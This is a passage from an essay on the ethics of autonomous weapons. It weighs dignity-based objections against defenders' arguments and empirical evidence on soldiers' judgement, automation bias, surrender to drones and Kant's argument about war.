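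Her example of the virus is not decisive, because people do not ordinarily send viruses. A nobleman could complain to the king about being arrested by a kennel boy, but not about catching a fever, because the insult would come from the king's choice of whom to send. Whether sending a machine is insulting then depends largely on what people take the act to mean, and this is the weakness of Sparrow's argument from convention.

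A more general reply is that a person can be wronged without losing anything. Suppose a judge convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin and gives him the sentence he would have received after a fair trial. The man is no worse off, but the judge has still wronged him. Similarly, the infantryman might be wronged more by being killed by the munition than by the mortar, even if he loses no more. The example does not show that he is, because the guilty man had a right to a trial, and the critic still has to say what the infantryman had a right to.

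### The missing property

Kahn asks the critics to name a property that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that is always incompatible with human dignity. He thinks they have struggled to agree on one. The table applies these two conditions to the main candidates, considering only weapons that target people.

| Candidate property | Do all autonomous weapons have it? | Do only they have it? | Does it always offend dignity? |
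|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody considers this particular victim | Yes | No, artillery often has it too | If so, much ordinary warfare does as well |
| What picks the victim feels nothing | Yes, at present | No, a mine feels nothing either | Doubtful |
| The attacker is in no danger | No, an operator may be near the front | No, drone pilots may be far away | Doubtful |
| The victim cannot surrender | No, software might recognise surrender | No, nobody can surrender to a shell | Doubtful |
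| Software selects the victim after the last human choice | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition | Disputed |

The last candidate easily meets the first condition, because it is what makes a weapon autonomous. It is harder to show that it always offends dignity. To illustrate the intuition that it does, Kahn gives the example of a university that has to clear disease-carrying vermin from a derelict building. Few people would mind if the university sent a robot to find and kill the vermin, but many do mind when a robot does this to human beings, perhaps because, as Sparrow also suggests, it seems to treat them as vermin.

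In Leveringhaus's terms, the person who programs an autonomous weapon to attack enemy combatants makes a macro-choice, and the weapon then makes a micro-choice about which of them to attack. He doubts that the micro-choice violates anyone's dignity, because artillery kills just as impersonally.

A critic could object that a machine, unlike a human killer, doesn't understand what a life is worth. Leveringhaus thinks this objection depends on a disputed theory of killing. The machine's lack of understanding matters a great deal if the permissibility of a killing depends on the killer's state of mind (the agent-centred view), but much less if it depends on whether the victim has become liable to attack (the target-centred view). He also doubts that human killers meet the standard. NATO's bomber pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet, received coordinates and released their bombs without seeing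 their targets. He concludes that either all such killing threatens dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does.

That choice seems too stark. If dignity depends on how much of the decision people keep, killing can respect it to different degrees, and a critic can object to the worst cases without becoming a pacifist. Kahn's conditions are also stricter than most critics need. If a reason for opposing autonomous weapons also applies to some other weapons, the critic can oppose those too. A legal ban can be justified even if some uses of a weapon aren't wrong, just as a speed limit is justified even though some drivers could safely exceed it on an empty road.

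Kahn's challenge works better against what he calls Prohibitionism, the view that dignity never permits using autonomous weapons. He needs only one acceptable use to refute it. He prefers what he calls Weak Restrictionism, the view that dignity sometimes forbids, sometimes permits and sometimes even requires using these weapons.

### One hundred wrongful deaths or sixty

Kahn supports his view with three imaginary cases. In the first, an officer in a just war has to capture a strategic point, but the only soldiers available would probably attack civilians. She also has advanced autonomous weapons that could reliably tell civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks dignity permits her to use the weapons. In the second case, capturing the point would also prevent mass atrocities, and he thinks dignity requires her to use them. In the third, she also has a company of well-behaved soldiers, but the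 machines would be even better at sparing civilians. Kahn thinks she must still send the machines unless there is a strong reason not to.

Invented numbers make it easier to see where people would disagree with Kahn. Suppose an army can fight a campaign either with people choosing every target or with autonomous weapons. Either way, it wins and kills 1,000 enemy soldiers whom it may lawfully attack. It also wrongfully kills 100 civilians if people choose the targets, or 60 if machines do. But Kahn himself wrote in July 2022 that there were few if any settings in which one could expect such weapons to tell civilians from combatants better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

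A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, sees 40 fewer deaths and chooses the machines. She could count indignity as a bad result too. If the army uses machines, 1,060 people die by machine. Let *d* stand for how bad that indignity is, as a fraction of the badness of a wrongful death. The machines still give the better result if:

60 + 1,060*d* < 100

This holds when *d* is less than about 0.038. If the indignity of dying by machine were even a twenty-fifth as bad as a wrongful death, the consequentialist would have to choose human targeting. Most consequentialists would probably set *d* close to zero, since the victims may never notice the difference. They would worry more about effects outside the campaign. If having the machines led the army's government to fight one more war, that war could easily kill more than 40 people.

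A Kantian who accepts the dignity objection rejects the machines even if they would kill fewer civilians. As Leveringhaus notes, duty-based theories do not allow trade-offs between dignity and good results. The Kantian still has a duty to protect the 40 civilians through better training, stricter orders and calling off doubtful attacks, and he can fairly object that the example leaves these options out. But if human targeting really would kill 100 civilians, he has to explain why he may order it. He could say that the army does not intend those deaths, whereas it would deliberately let machines choose all its victims. This answer is uncomfortable because he knows roughly how many civilians will die.

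Another Kantian might think that the officer who launches a weapon under narrow orders has made the decision himself. On this view, there is no violation of dignity to weigh against the 40 lives. Since the officer must also treat the civilians as ends, he has a strong reason to choose the machines. Kantians can therefore disagree about this case even if they agree about whether lives can be added up.

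A rights theorist asks who would have a complaint if an army switched to machines. Suppose all civilians in an area face the same risk, and the switch lowers each person's chance of a wrongful death from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Each of them then has reason to want the switch, and the army is not sacrificing some civilians to save others. The answer could change if the risk were uneven. If the software often mistook farm tools for rifles, farmers might be in more danger than before, and they could complain that the army was making townspeople safer at their expense.

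The enemy soldiers have no right not to be attacked, but they may have a separate right not to die by a machine's decision. Kahn ranks such claims by dividing dignity into two levels. Torture, rape and enslavement violate basic dignity because they damage a person's fundamental ability to direct their own life. Lesser indignities, such as some forms of bigotry, violate non-basic dignity. He thinks needlessly endangering civilians probably violates basic dignity, while expressing contempt for a combatant violates only the non-basic kind. He gives basic dignity near-absolute priority, so a rights theorist who follows him should choose the machines.

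Kahn admits that he states this priority rather dogmatically. If it were absolute, the army would have to use machines even to reduce wrongful deaths from 100 to 99, even though this would treat 1,000 soldiers with contempt. A rights theorist who follows Heyns would also reject the priority, because Heyns thinks the soldiers' right to life is at stake as well as their dignity. This theorist would therefore refuse to use the machines, as the first Kantian does.

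### The ideal warfare scenario

Better machines might kill far fewer than 60 civilians, and Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, imagines a war in which they kill nobody at all. In his "ideal warfare scenario", two nations agree to settle a dispute by sending only machines into a zone without civilians, and to accept the result. It resembles a duel in which each side sends a champion. Madock also assumes that the outcome will not put a tyrant in power. He then argues as follows:

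1. A war in which nobody suffers or dies is permissible.
2. The ideal scenario is such a war, and the nations fight it with autonomous weapons.
3. Some theories hold that autonomous weapons are wrong because they cannot respect their opponents or cannot act for the right reasons, and these theories imply that the scenario is wrong.
4. So those theories are mistaken.

Madock accepts that there might still be nobody responsible for a machine's mistakes, but he thinks this matters little compared with saving countless lives. He does not recommend using the weapons, and he considers his scenario unlikely. He concludes that philosophers have not yet identified what is wrong with autonomous weapons.

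The third step is the weak one, because Sparrow's argument concerns the respect that an attacker owes the people he might kill, and the scenario includes no such people. A machine that destroys another machine does not disrespect it, any more than a Phalanx gun disrespects a missile. The requirement to kill for the right reasons also does not obviously apply when nobody dies. Critics can therefore approve of Madock's duel and still object to machines that kill people.

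A war with human soldiers and flawless machines is a harder test for the critics. Suppose the machines attack only lawful targets, accept every surrender and use no more force than necessary. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First*, believe something would still be wrong. They warn campaigners against relying on the principle of distinction, because this suggests that attacking combatants with these weapons is acceptable as long as civilians are unharmed. In their view, only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, and that argument is harder to counter with a technological fix.

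Koch offers what may be the best reason for this view. He would let a robot remove his appendix if it had a better record than human surgeons, so he does not object to machines acting on people's bodies. But killing, unlike surgery, is final and does not serve the person it is done to. Koch thinks the killer must at least be aware of killing a human being. A machine without consciousness lacks this awareness, and for it killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones. The people who use the machine do wrong, however accurate it is, because they choose a technology that bypasses this awareness.

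This standard has the advantage that an ordinary soldier can meet it, because it does not require the killer to feel compassion or to deliberate about each victim. A mortar crew can probably meet it too, because they know that their shells will kill people. But the officer who sends a munition over the wood also knows that it will kill people. To condemn the officer and not the mortar crew, Koch would have to require that somebody be aware of each particular killing as it happens, and the mortar crew may not meet that requirement either.

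Koch also has doubts about the dignity argument. Kant distinguished the person as a moral being from the person we observe. If dignity belongs only to the moral being, nothing that happens to a body can affect it, and a rule against violating dignity would be pointless. If a violation is something observable, such as reducing a person to data, killing with older weapons violates dignity too. Observable standards also lead to odd boundaries. We might have to say that a soldier who takes ten minutes to die keeps his dignity while one who takes an hour does not. Koch admits that his argument rests on moral intuition and advises campaigners to give more weight to security risks.

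Engineers might one day try to give machines the awareness they lack, but Madock sees a problem with the related proposal to build a machine that could truly bear responsibility. Such a machine would need something like human moral reasoning, and it would then deserve the moral consideration we give to people. Sending it to war would be like sending a soldier, so there would be little point in building it.

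### Defenders who think morality favours the machines

Some philosophers claim that we have moral reasons to develop autonomous weapons. Erich Riesen gives two in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He starts from Bradley Strawser's principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Strawser used this principle to defend piloted drones, but thought that the objections to autonomous weapons outweighed it. Riesen extends it to psychological harm and to what he calls moral risk, the risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. A drone pilot in Nevada is physically safe but may still suffer from trauma or guilt. Riesen thinks an army would have strong reason to use machines that obeyed the laws of war as well as piloted systems do on average, even if they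 were no better at sparing civilians.

Riesen expects the blame for mistakes to shift from young soldiers to commanders, manufacturers and regulators. He considers this an improvement because he thinks guilt is like pain, and it is better for a hundred people to suffer one unit of pain than for one person to suffer a hundred. But guilt also gives people a reason to be careful. Riesen accepts that a drone pilot who feels less responsible might kill more people unjustly, and replies that spreading the blame cannot change how a machine behaves. However, spreading the blame could still affect how carefully people design and test the machine. Critics who think somebody owes the victim an answer will also be unimpressed by a system in which each person is only slightly responsible.

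Riesen's other reason is that a machine has no life to protect. It can hold its fire until its target is confirmed, or remain under fire while trying to disarm someone. He cites John Canning's hope for a weapon that would target other weapons instead of people. Riesen acknowledges that remotely controlled robots could do this too, but the point about dignity is still serious. An infantryman would presumably prefer being disarmed by a machine to being killed by a sniper. Riesen concludes that states should not ban autonomous weapons now, but leaves open whether using them would be right all things considered.

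MacIntosh argues that the rule of law favours automation. Law is meant to apply the same principles to everyone, but human officials are partial, impulsive and easily tired. Programmers can work without the pressure of battle, and other people can check their code. He imagines a foreign government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons for revenge. Autonomous weapons programmed by that government might be more just and spare more lives. He thinks human control matters less than whether morality controls what happens. A machine serving as a general might give more moral orders than a human one.

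Impartial treatment under a common rule is close to Kant's ideal, so critics cannot dismiss this argument as a mere appeal to efficiency. But MacIntosh's everyday examples include software that reviews tax returns, and a taxpayer can appeal against a mistake, while the infantryman cannot. MacIntosh also sets a demanding condition, that people should let a device choose its own behaviour only when it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the setting where it operates.

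MacIntosh also accepts that a machine that cares about nothing could not fully belong to Kant's "kingdom of ends", the imagined community whose members make the laws they live by. He says it might be fit to rule us but not to vote with us. A critic could object that something outside the community would then be deciding which members die. MacIntosh could answer that the machine only applies laws the members made. This answer is convincing when the laws are specific, but less so when they leave the machine a lot to interpret.

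### Sharkey's case for a ban that does not rest on dignity

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, agrees with many of the sceptics' points but wants a ban. Sharkey thinks that autonomous weapons do violate dignity, and doubts only that this is the best reason for opposing them. She divides the objections into three types:

- **What the machines can do.** Autonomous weapons cannot reliably follow the laws of war.
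- **What the machines should do.** People ought to make lethal decisions even if machines could follow the law. The dignity objection belongs here.
- **What the machines would lead to.** Autonomous weapons could make wars more likely and the world less stable.

She finds the objections about machines' ability the most convincing. She draws on Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, who argues that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants because their sensors are not good enough, nobody has written a definition of a civilian that a computer could apply, and they do not understand social situations. A person might realise that some insurgents are burying their dead, or that somebody has forced a child to carry a rifle. Sharkey also separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. Software might choose the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school, but it could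 not judge whether the military advantage justified attacking there.

Sharkey considers dignity a weaker ground for objecting to autonomous weapons because people disagree about what it means and because many other things violate it. She applies the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires. Autonomous weapons would threaten at least four of them: living a life of normal length, moving about freely, developing emotionally without overwhelming fear, and having control over one's surroundings. Other weapons threaten these too, and technologies that are not weapons can as well. She thinks that leaving old people entirely in the care of robots would also violate their dignity.

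Sharkey accepts that "dignity" makes a good rallying cry, but shows that the word can commit people to very little. When scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. Sharkey asks what else the promise excludes, since it could cover all military research, all research on replacing human control with artificial intelligence, or only weapons that would break the laws of war.

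Sharkey's advice is nearly the opposite of Rosert and Sauer's. They prefer to argue from dignity because better technology might answer objections about what machines are able to do. She prefers those objections because she sees no good reason to expect that anyone can program or train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable. Her case therefore depends on a prediction about technology, while theirs depends on a moral claim that many people do not share.

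Sharkey suggests combining the objections, or choosing among them to suit the audience. Politicians may care most about stability, lawyers about human judgement and engineers about what the machines can do. This works as long as all the objections count against the weapons. If machines killed 60 civilians where people would have killed 100, the objection she finds most convincing would be much weaker, and the case for a ban would depend much more on dignity than she thinks it should.

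## What human judgement adds in combat

Critics of autonomous weapons tend to picture a soldier who notices that something is wrong and holds his fire, while defenders tend to picture one who is exhausted, frightened or out for revenge. Every army has both kinds of soldier, and the same person can be both within a week. The dispute is therefore partly about how often soldiers spare people whom a machine would kill, and how often they kill people whom it would spare.

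### Soldiers who held their fire

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer collects stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and could not bring themselves to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, spared a man running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he no longer looked like a Fascist but like a fellow creature. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, watched an Austrian light a cigarette and could not fire. He offered the shot to his corporal, who also refused. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view of their trench and scared him away. Walzer thinks all these men had a right to shoot.

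Another of his cases shows how fragile such mercy is. The poet Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath, disliked the idea of killing a naked man, and handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German.

Leveringhaus doubts that machine killing violates dignity, but he still wants a person at the point where force is used. A soldier about to pull the trigger is free not to, and Leveringhaus thinks we need that freedom to keep our humanity in war. In his view, sparing a lawful target may be admirable without being a duty, and it would be wrong to pity a militia on its way to a massacre.

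The infantryman resting in the wood is in much the same position as the German at Anzio. A sniper might choose not to shoot him, but the munition would attack him anyway, and the officer who launched it had to decide before anyone was visible. Leveringhaus's argument therefore favours any weapon that shows its user the target. Like other objections to the munition, it also counts against artillery.

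Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, points out in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the sergeant at Anzio thought his men should have killed the German, who would now tell his friends where the men's trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to murder prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, which would be a bad result if it was defending its country. These are real dangers of mercy, although nobody knows what the German did next, and he may never have shot anyone.

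Heller also argues that compassion plays little part in modern war, because a bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see whom it is killing and a drone pilot sees only smudges on a screen. The point about bombers is right, but the one about drones is out of date. Small drones in Ukraine fly close enough for the pilot to see a man's face and gestures, so the kind of moment Walzer describes may now be more common than it was for most of the twentieth century.

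### The frightened soldier

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case for the other side in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Its main point, according to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, is that human beings are "notoriously unreliable systems" who often commit war crimes. A robot has no friends to avenge and, as Riesen also argues, no life of its own to protect. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each planned attack against stored prohibitions and blocks any that breaks them. Changing the permanent rules would require special two-key permission. However, the governor can only block attacks that the machine recognises as prohibited, so it would not stop an attack on a civilian whom the software had mistaken for a soldier.

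Heller takes up the psychological side of Arkin's case. He thinks critics compare real machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps his anger under control. To show how far real people are from this, he brings together dozens of studies, including these:

| People studied | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian military cadets | Extreme lack of sleep | 59 per cent would obey an order to shoot at people nobody had identified as combatants |
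| Police officers | High anxiety | Wrong decisions about whether to shoot nearly doubled, to almost 20 per cent |
| Experienced infantry | High anxiety | Shooting accuracy fell by 20 to 40 per cent |
| Soldiers | 49 minutes of mentally demanding work | Mistaken shots became 16 per cent more likely |

In the police study, the officers had to tell armed suspects from surrendering ones, so some of their errors meant shooting a person who had given up. Heller also cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal, an American lawyer, that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion cannot prevent these deaths, because the soldier believes he is killing an enemy. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The forces involved had taken an arch on the building as a sign that it was the Taliban base they were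 looking for, although arches are common in the area.

These studies compare tired or anxious people with calmer ones, and none of them includes a machine. An army could also protect people from exhaustion and mortal fear by moving them away from the front, which is a more modest remedy than removing the human. A rested drone pilot in a bunker has little reason to shoot in self-defence, so Arkin's argument about fear is strongest when the machine would replace an infantryman. His argument about revenge still applies to the pilot, since safety does not prevent hatred, and some drone pilots have hunted civilians.

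### The idealised machine

In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* printed a symposium on Heller's article, which it had also published. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, whom Haiden quotes as complaining that software turns people into statistical objects, wrote one of the replies, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). They deny that any critic's case depends on soldiers being mostly good. They think it matters that a machine cannot grasp what a violent death is, even when the person it replaces is badly flawed, and they add that the laws of war were written for flawed people.

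Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an imaginary machine. He had supported his view of machine vision with a Chinese company's claim to classify consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and with a weapon detector that recognised some guns with nearly 95 per cent certainty. They traced the second figure to a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well a machine would identify a muddy man in a ruined village. They add that recognising what people are doing is harder than recognising objects, because the same action can look different each time and different actions can look alike.

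Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that corporate claims deserve suspicion but defends comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon would obey the law there at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state must show this. He thinks machines could meet that standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in a crowded city it might take decades or never happen. He says this prediction could turn out to be false, and complains that his critics have not said what evidence would change their minds.

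That complaint is only partly fair. Casualty figures cannot refute the claim that it is wrong for something that understands nothing to kill a person. But Schwarz and Renic also predict that these weapons will make war more brutal, and evidence could count against that prediction.

Marta Bo, another lawyer in the symposium, argues that without statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, there is nothing to compare the machine's mistakes with. Heller calls this a legitimate concern and answers that psychologists can estimate human error from simulations, and that armies have extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. But shooting accuracy doesn't measure whether soldiers aimed at the right person. If a state has to prove that its machine chooses targets as well as its soldiers do, it needs to know how well its soldiers choose, which is mostly unknown.

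### What troops in Iraq said about civilians

Defenders of autonomous weapons most often quote figures from a US Army mental health survey in Iraq, which Arkin also cites. In autumn 2006, an army team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. It was the fourth such survey of the war and the first that included questions about ethics and the treatment of civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that "All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect," the Sun Journal reported.

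In the same survey, 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines said they would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. About a tenth admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging property.

This is good evidence that many troops in a long and bitter war did not hold the attitudes that the critics assume soldiers have. It is weaker evidence about killing, because the team asked troops what they believed and what they had done to civilians, but did not measure how often they had shot the wrong person or decided not to shoot. A person who did not agree with the statement about dignity may have been undecided or have objected to the word "all". People can also treat civilians better than their answers suggest, or worse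 than they admit. More than 60 per cent of those surveyed knew someone killed or badly injured in the war, or had a casualty in their own team, and the army's acting surgeon general asked the public to read the answers about torture with that in mind.

Anger seems to affect soldiers' conduct. Heller cites a finding that angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit non-combatants and damage property. The finding does not show that anger caused the mistreatment, since heavy fighting could have caused both, but it fits Arkin's view of what goes wrong.

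The attitudes recorded in the survey can also change. After the survey and several ethically questionable incidents, the US Marine Corps changed how it taught ethics, and Clark (2009), in *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training*, says this has improved the decisions Marines make in combat. Clark, a Marine major with two tours in Iraq, was writing about his own branch of the military and wanted more such training, so his judgement needs independent support. Heller is pessimistic about training, but most of the research he relies on concerns mental shortcuts and emotions that distort judgement under pressure. Teaching troops that civilians deserve respect is a different task and may be easier.

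Clark invents a squad leader, Corporal Young, to show how mixed a soldier's motives can be. A landmine killed his sergeant two weeks earlier, and Young feels rage against the local people. But when fighters open fire from rooftops where villagers are standing, he first shouts to his men to check their targets, an order that a survey might miss even if it recorded his anger.

### How many soldiers fire

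If most soldiers were reluctant to kill, that would be strong evidence for the critics. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian Samuel Lyman Atwood Marshall claimed that on average no more than about 15 per cent of American infantrymen in a Second World War engagement fired at the enemy, and about a quarter in the best units. He attributed this partly to fear, but also to a deep and often unconscious resistance to killing another human being. He said his evidence came from group interviews with about 400 infantry companies soon after they had fought.

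Historians doubt that Marshall ever counted how many soldiers fired their weapons. In 1988 the American historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no such tallies. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen, a Canadian historian, later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the war and found little sign of men who would not shoot.

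Even an accurate count of soldiers who did not fire would not measure mercy. An infantryman may not fire because he cannot see anyone, because he is carrying ammunition, or because firing would give away his position. Soldiers who keep their heads down out of fear are not exercising the freedom to choose not to shoot that Leveringhaus describes.

Defenders of autonomous weapons rely on a figure with similar faults. Heller writes that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it, citing a claim that 90 per cent of soldiers in the Vietnam War shot at the enemy. But shooting at a line of trees where the enemy may be hiding differs from killing a man you can see in a bath. Writers usually present the Vietnam figure as the end of a series that begins with Marshall's 15 per cent, to show that better training overcame men's reluctance. If Marshall made up his figure,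 there may have been much less reluctance to overcome.

### Approving what a machine proposes

A common compromise is to let software propose targets and have a person approve each one. Schwarz and Renic doubt that this preserves much judgement. They cite a report that an operator in Project Maven, an American targeting programme, could sign off "as many as 80 targets in an hour of work", or one every 45 seconds. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published a similar account of Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army disputed the account.

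Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and two colleagues had 80 students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid and some with only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65 per cent of the time.

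In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a situation closer to combat. Volunteers looked briefly at images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their decisions became less accurate. The volunteers were not trained operators and nobody's life was at stake, so real crews might be more careful, though they would also be more tired.

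Experience with artificial intelligence affects how people respond to its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or a computer. People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little trusted it too much. This overtrust levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore help, but a short course could lead people to trust the advice too much.

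Trained crews have mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen. The crew had the authority to hold their fire but only moments to question the classification.

Heller agrees that automation bias is real, but notes that people also ignore machines that are right. He concludes that people should be in the loop when the machine is unreliable and out of it when the machine is reliable. This overlooks the difficulty that operators need to overrule an unreliable machine and, as the research shows, often fail to do so. Requiring human approval also does not guarantee the freedom that Leveringhaus values. An operator who approves targets in seconds can refuse in principle, but has little chance to see anything that might make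 him want to refuse.

### Surrendering to a machine

Surrender is a good case for comparing people with machines because the law leaves no discretion. It bans attacks on soldiers who have surrendered, or whose wounds leave them unable to fight, unless they start fighting again or try to escape.

Sparrow argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that recognising surrender means recognising an intention. The signals vary between places and between kinds of unit, and the two sides may understand them differently. A weapon would also have to tell real surrender from a trick. Heller replies that the law depends on what a soldier does, not on what he wants. A man who lays down his rifle and raises his hands is protected even if his enemies suspect him, but wanting to surrender does not protect a soldier who shows no sign of it. Heller therefore treats recognising surrender as recognising a short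 list of actions, such as raising hands or waving a white flag. If a man who has surrendered reaches for his rifle, a machine could detect that too, and it could wait longer before firing than a frightened soldier would.

Heller is right about the standard cases, but other cases need more than a list. A badly wounded soldier may give no signal. From above, an unconscious man can look like one who is asleep, yet the law protects the unconscious man and lets the enemy kill the sleeping one. Other hard cases include a man who has lost an arm and a man crawling out of a collapsed dugout with his rifle still strapped to him. People also get these cases wrong, but they can use more than posture and shape to try to work out what has happened.

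By the end of 2022, Ukraine's military had published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin gestured to a Ukrainian drone from a trench, pleading for his life. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, which interviewed him in captivity, the Ukrainians watching the video decided to spare him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He followed it to their lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region without infantry. Flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives had attacked a Russian position, and when another robot approached, the survivors held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender. In early 2026, Ukrainian footage showed Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot armed with a machine gun.

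These surrenders show that a soldier can give himself up without a human enemy nearby, which weakens the claim that he must be able to plead with someone in front of him. But in every case an operator controlled the machine and people were watching through a camera, so the surrenders are not evidence that software can accept one. Anitin's pleading and the written sign were improvised, and a program that looked only for raised hands might have missed both.

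The radio or cable link made these surrenders possible. Without one, if the infantryman in the wood hears the munition coming and throws away his rifle, nobody on the other side will know unless the software detects it. Sparrow accepts that this may not matter when there is little time between launch and impact, since a soldier cannot surrender to a shell in flight either. But he thinks it matters a great deal for a weapon that searches for hours, because many people may try to surrender to it in that time. A drone can lead a prisoner across a field, but a munition with ten minutes of battery left can only fly away, even if it recognises the surrender. The man may then pick up his rifle again, or a second munition may arrive.

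Human soldiers do not reliably accept surrender. In February 2025, United Nations monitors reported that since the end of August 2024 they had recorded 24 incidents in which Russian forces executed 79 captured or surrendering Ukrainian soldiers. Misread signals probably explain few of these killings. A machine that recognised raised hands and always obeyed a rule against killing anyone who had surrendered would not have committed them, although commanders who wanted no prisoners could leave that rule out.

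### Counting restraint and error

The comparison of wrongful deaths in Kahn's cases assumed that somebody knew how people and machines would perform. To find out, researchers would have to study both in the same encounters. Drones make this easier than it used to be, because they film the people they pass over as well as those they attack. Researchers could take a random sample of flights, including those that ended without a strike, and run targeting software on the recorded footage. Independent reviewers who did not know what the pilot or the software had chosen would then judge whether an attack would have been lawful. Researchers could learn what human judgement adds only from the cases in which the pilot and the software disagreed.

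| Pilot | Software | Person on the ground | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fire | Would have attacked | Civilian, or soldier who had surrendered | Human judgement prevented a wrongful killing |
| Attacked | Would have held fire | Civilian, or soldier who had surrendered | Human judgement caused a wrongful killing |
| Held fire | Would have attacked | Lawful target | Mercy, or a missed opportunity |
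| Attacked | Would have held fire | Lawful target | The software missed a target |

If cases of the first kind clearly outnumbered those of the second, human judgement would be preventing more wrongful killing than it caused. If the second kind were more common, Arkin and Heller would be right about that weapon in that setting. The number of cases of the third kind would show how often modern soldiers behave like the men at Anzio. Data alone could not settle what Leveringhaus and Heller dispute about these cases, because Leveringhaus would count them in favour of human control and Heller might count some of them against it.

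Researchers would need armies to hand over footage that embarrassed them, and reviewers could not always tell a farmer from a fighter on video. Pilots sometimes hold their fire for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as a weak signal, so researchers would also need the radio traffic or interviews. Findings about drone pilots over open fields might not apply to infantry in a city.

Operators who approve a machine's proposals would need a separate test. An army could plant known mistakes among the targets in an exercise, vary the time operators have to review each target, and count how many mistakes and how many correct targets they reject. If operators with 45 seconds let nearly all the mistakes through and operators with five minutes caught most of them, the army would have a rough idea of how much time a person needs to make a real decision about approving a target.

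## Whether wars last longer when machines fight them

A weapon that wronged nobody it killed could still do harm if it made wars longer. Critics who expect longer wars argue that people make peace partly because their own side is dying, and that an army of machines would remove that pressure. These critics often predict more frequent wars too, but the reasons for starting a war don't always apply to continuing it.

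### Citizens who bear the costs

The classic version of the argument is in the first definitive article of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where Kant argues that every state should be a republic. In a republic, he writes, the citizens decide whether to go to war, and they will naturally hesitate because they would have to fight, pay for the war themselves, repair the damage, and carry a debt that further wars would stop them from ever paying off. A ruler who treats the state as his property keeps his banquets, his hunting and his country houses whatever happens, so he can go to war for trivial reasons, "as though it were a pleasure party".

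Autonomous weapons would relieve citizens of only one of these burdens, the fighting. Citizens would still pay for the machines, and they would still have to rebuild if the enemy could reach their cities. But borrowing can delay the payment, and Kant's fourth preliminary article forbids states to borrow for their struggles with other states, because credit makes war easy and the debt grows without anyone noticing. If a republic bought its machines on credit and fought far from home, its citizens would be almost as comfortable as Kant's ruler for some years.

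Kant was writing about the decision to go to war. His argument extends to the length of wars only if citizens still have a say once the fighting has begun, for instance through elections or yearly votes on the military budget. If machines do the fighting, citizens might then continue a war that they would have ended if their children were dying in it.

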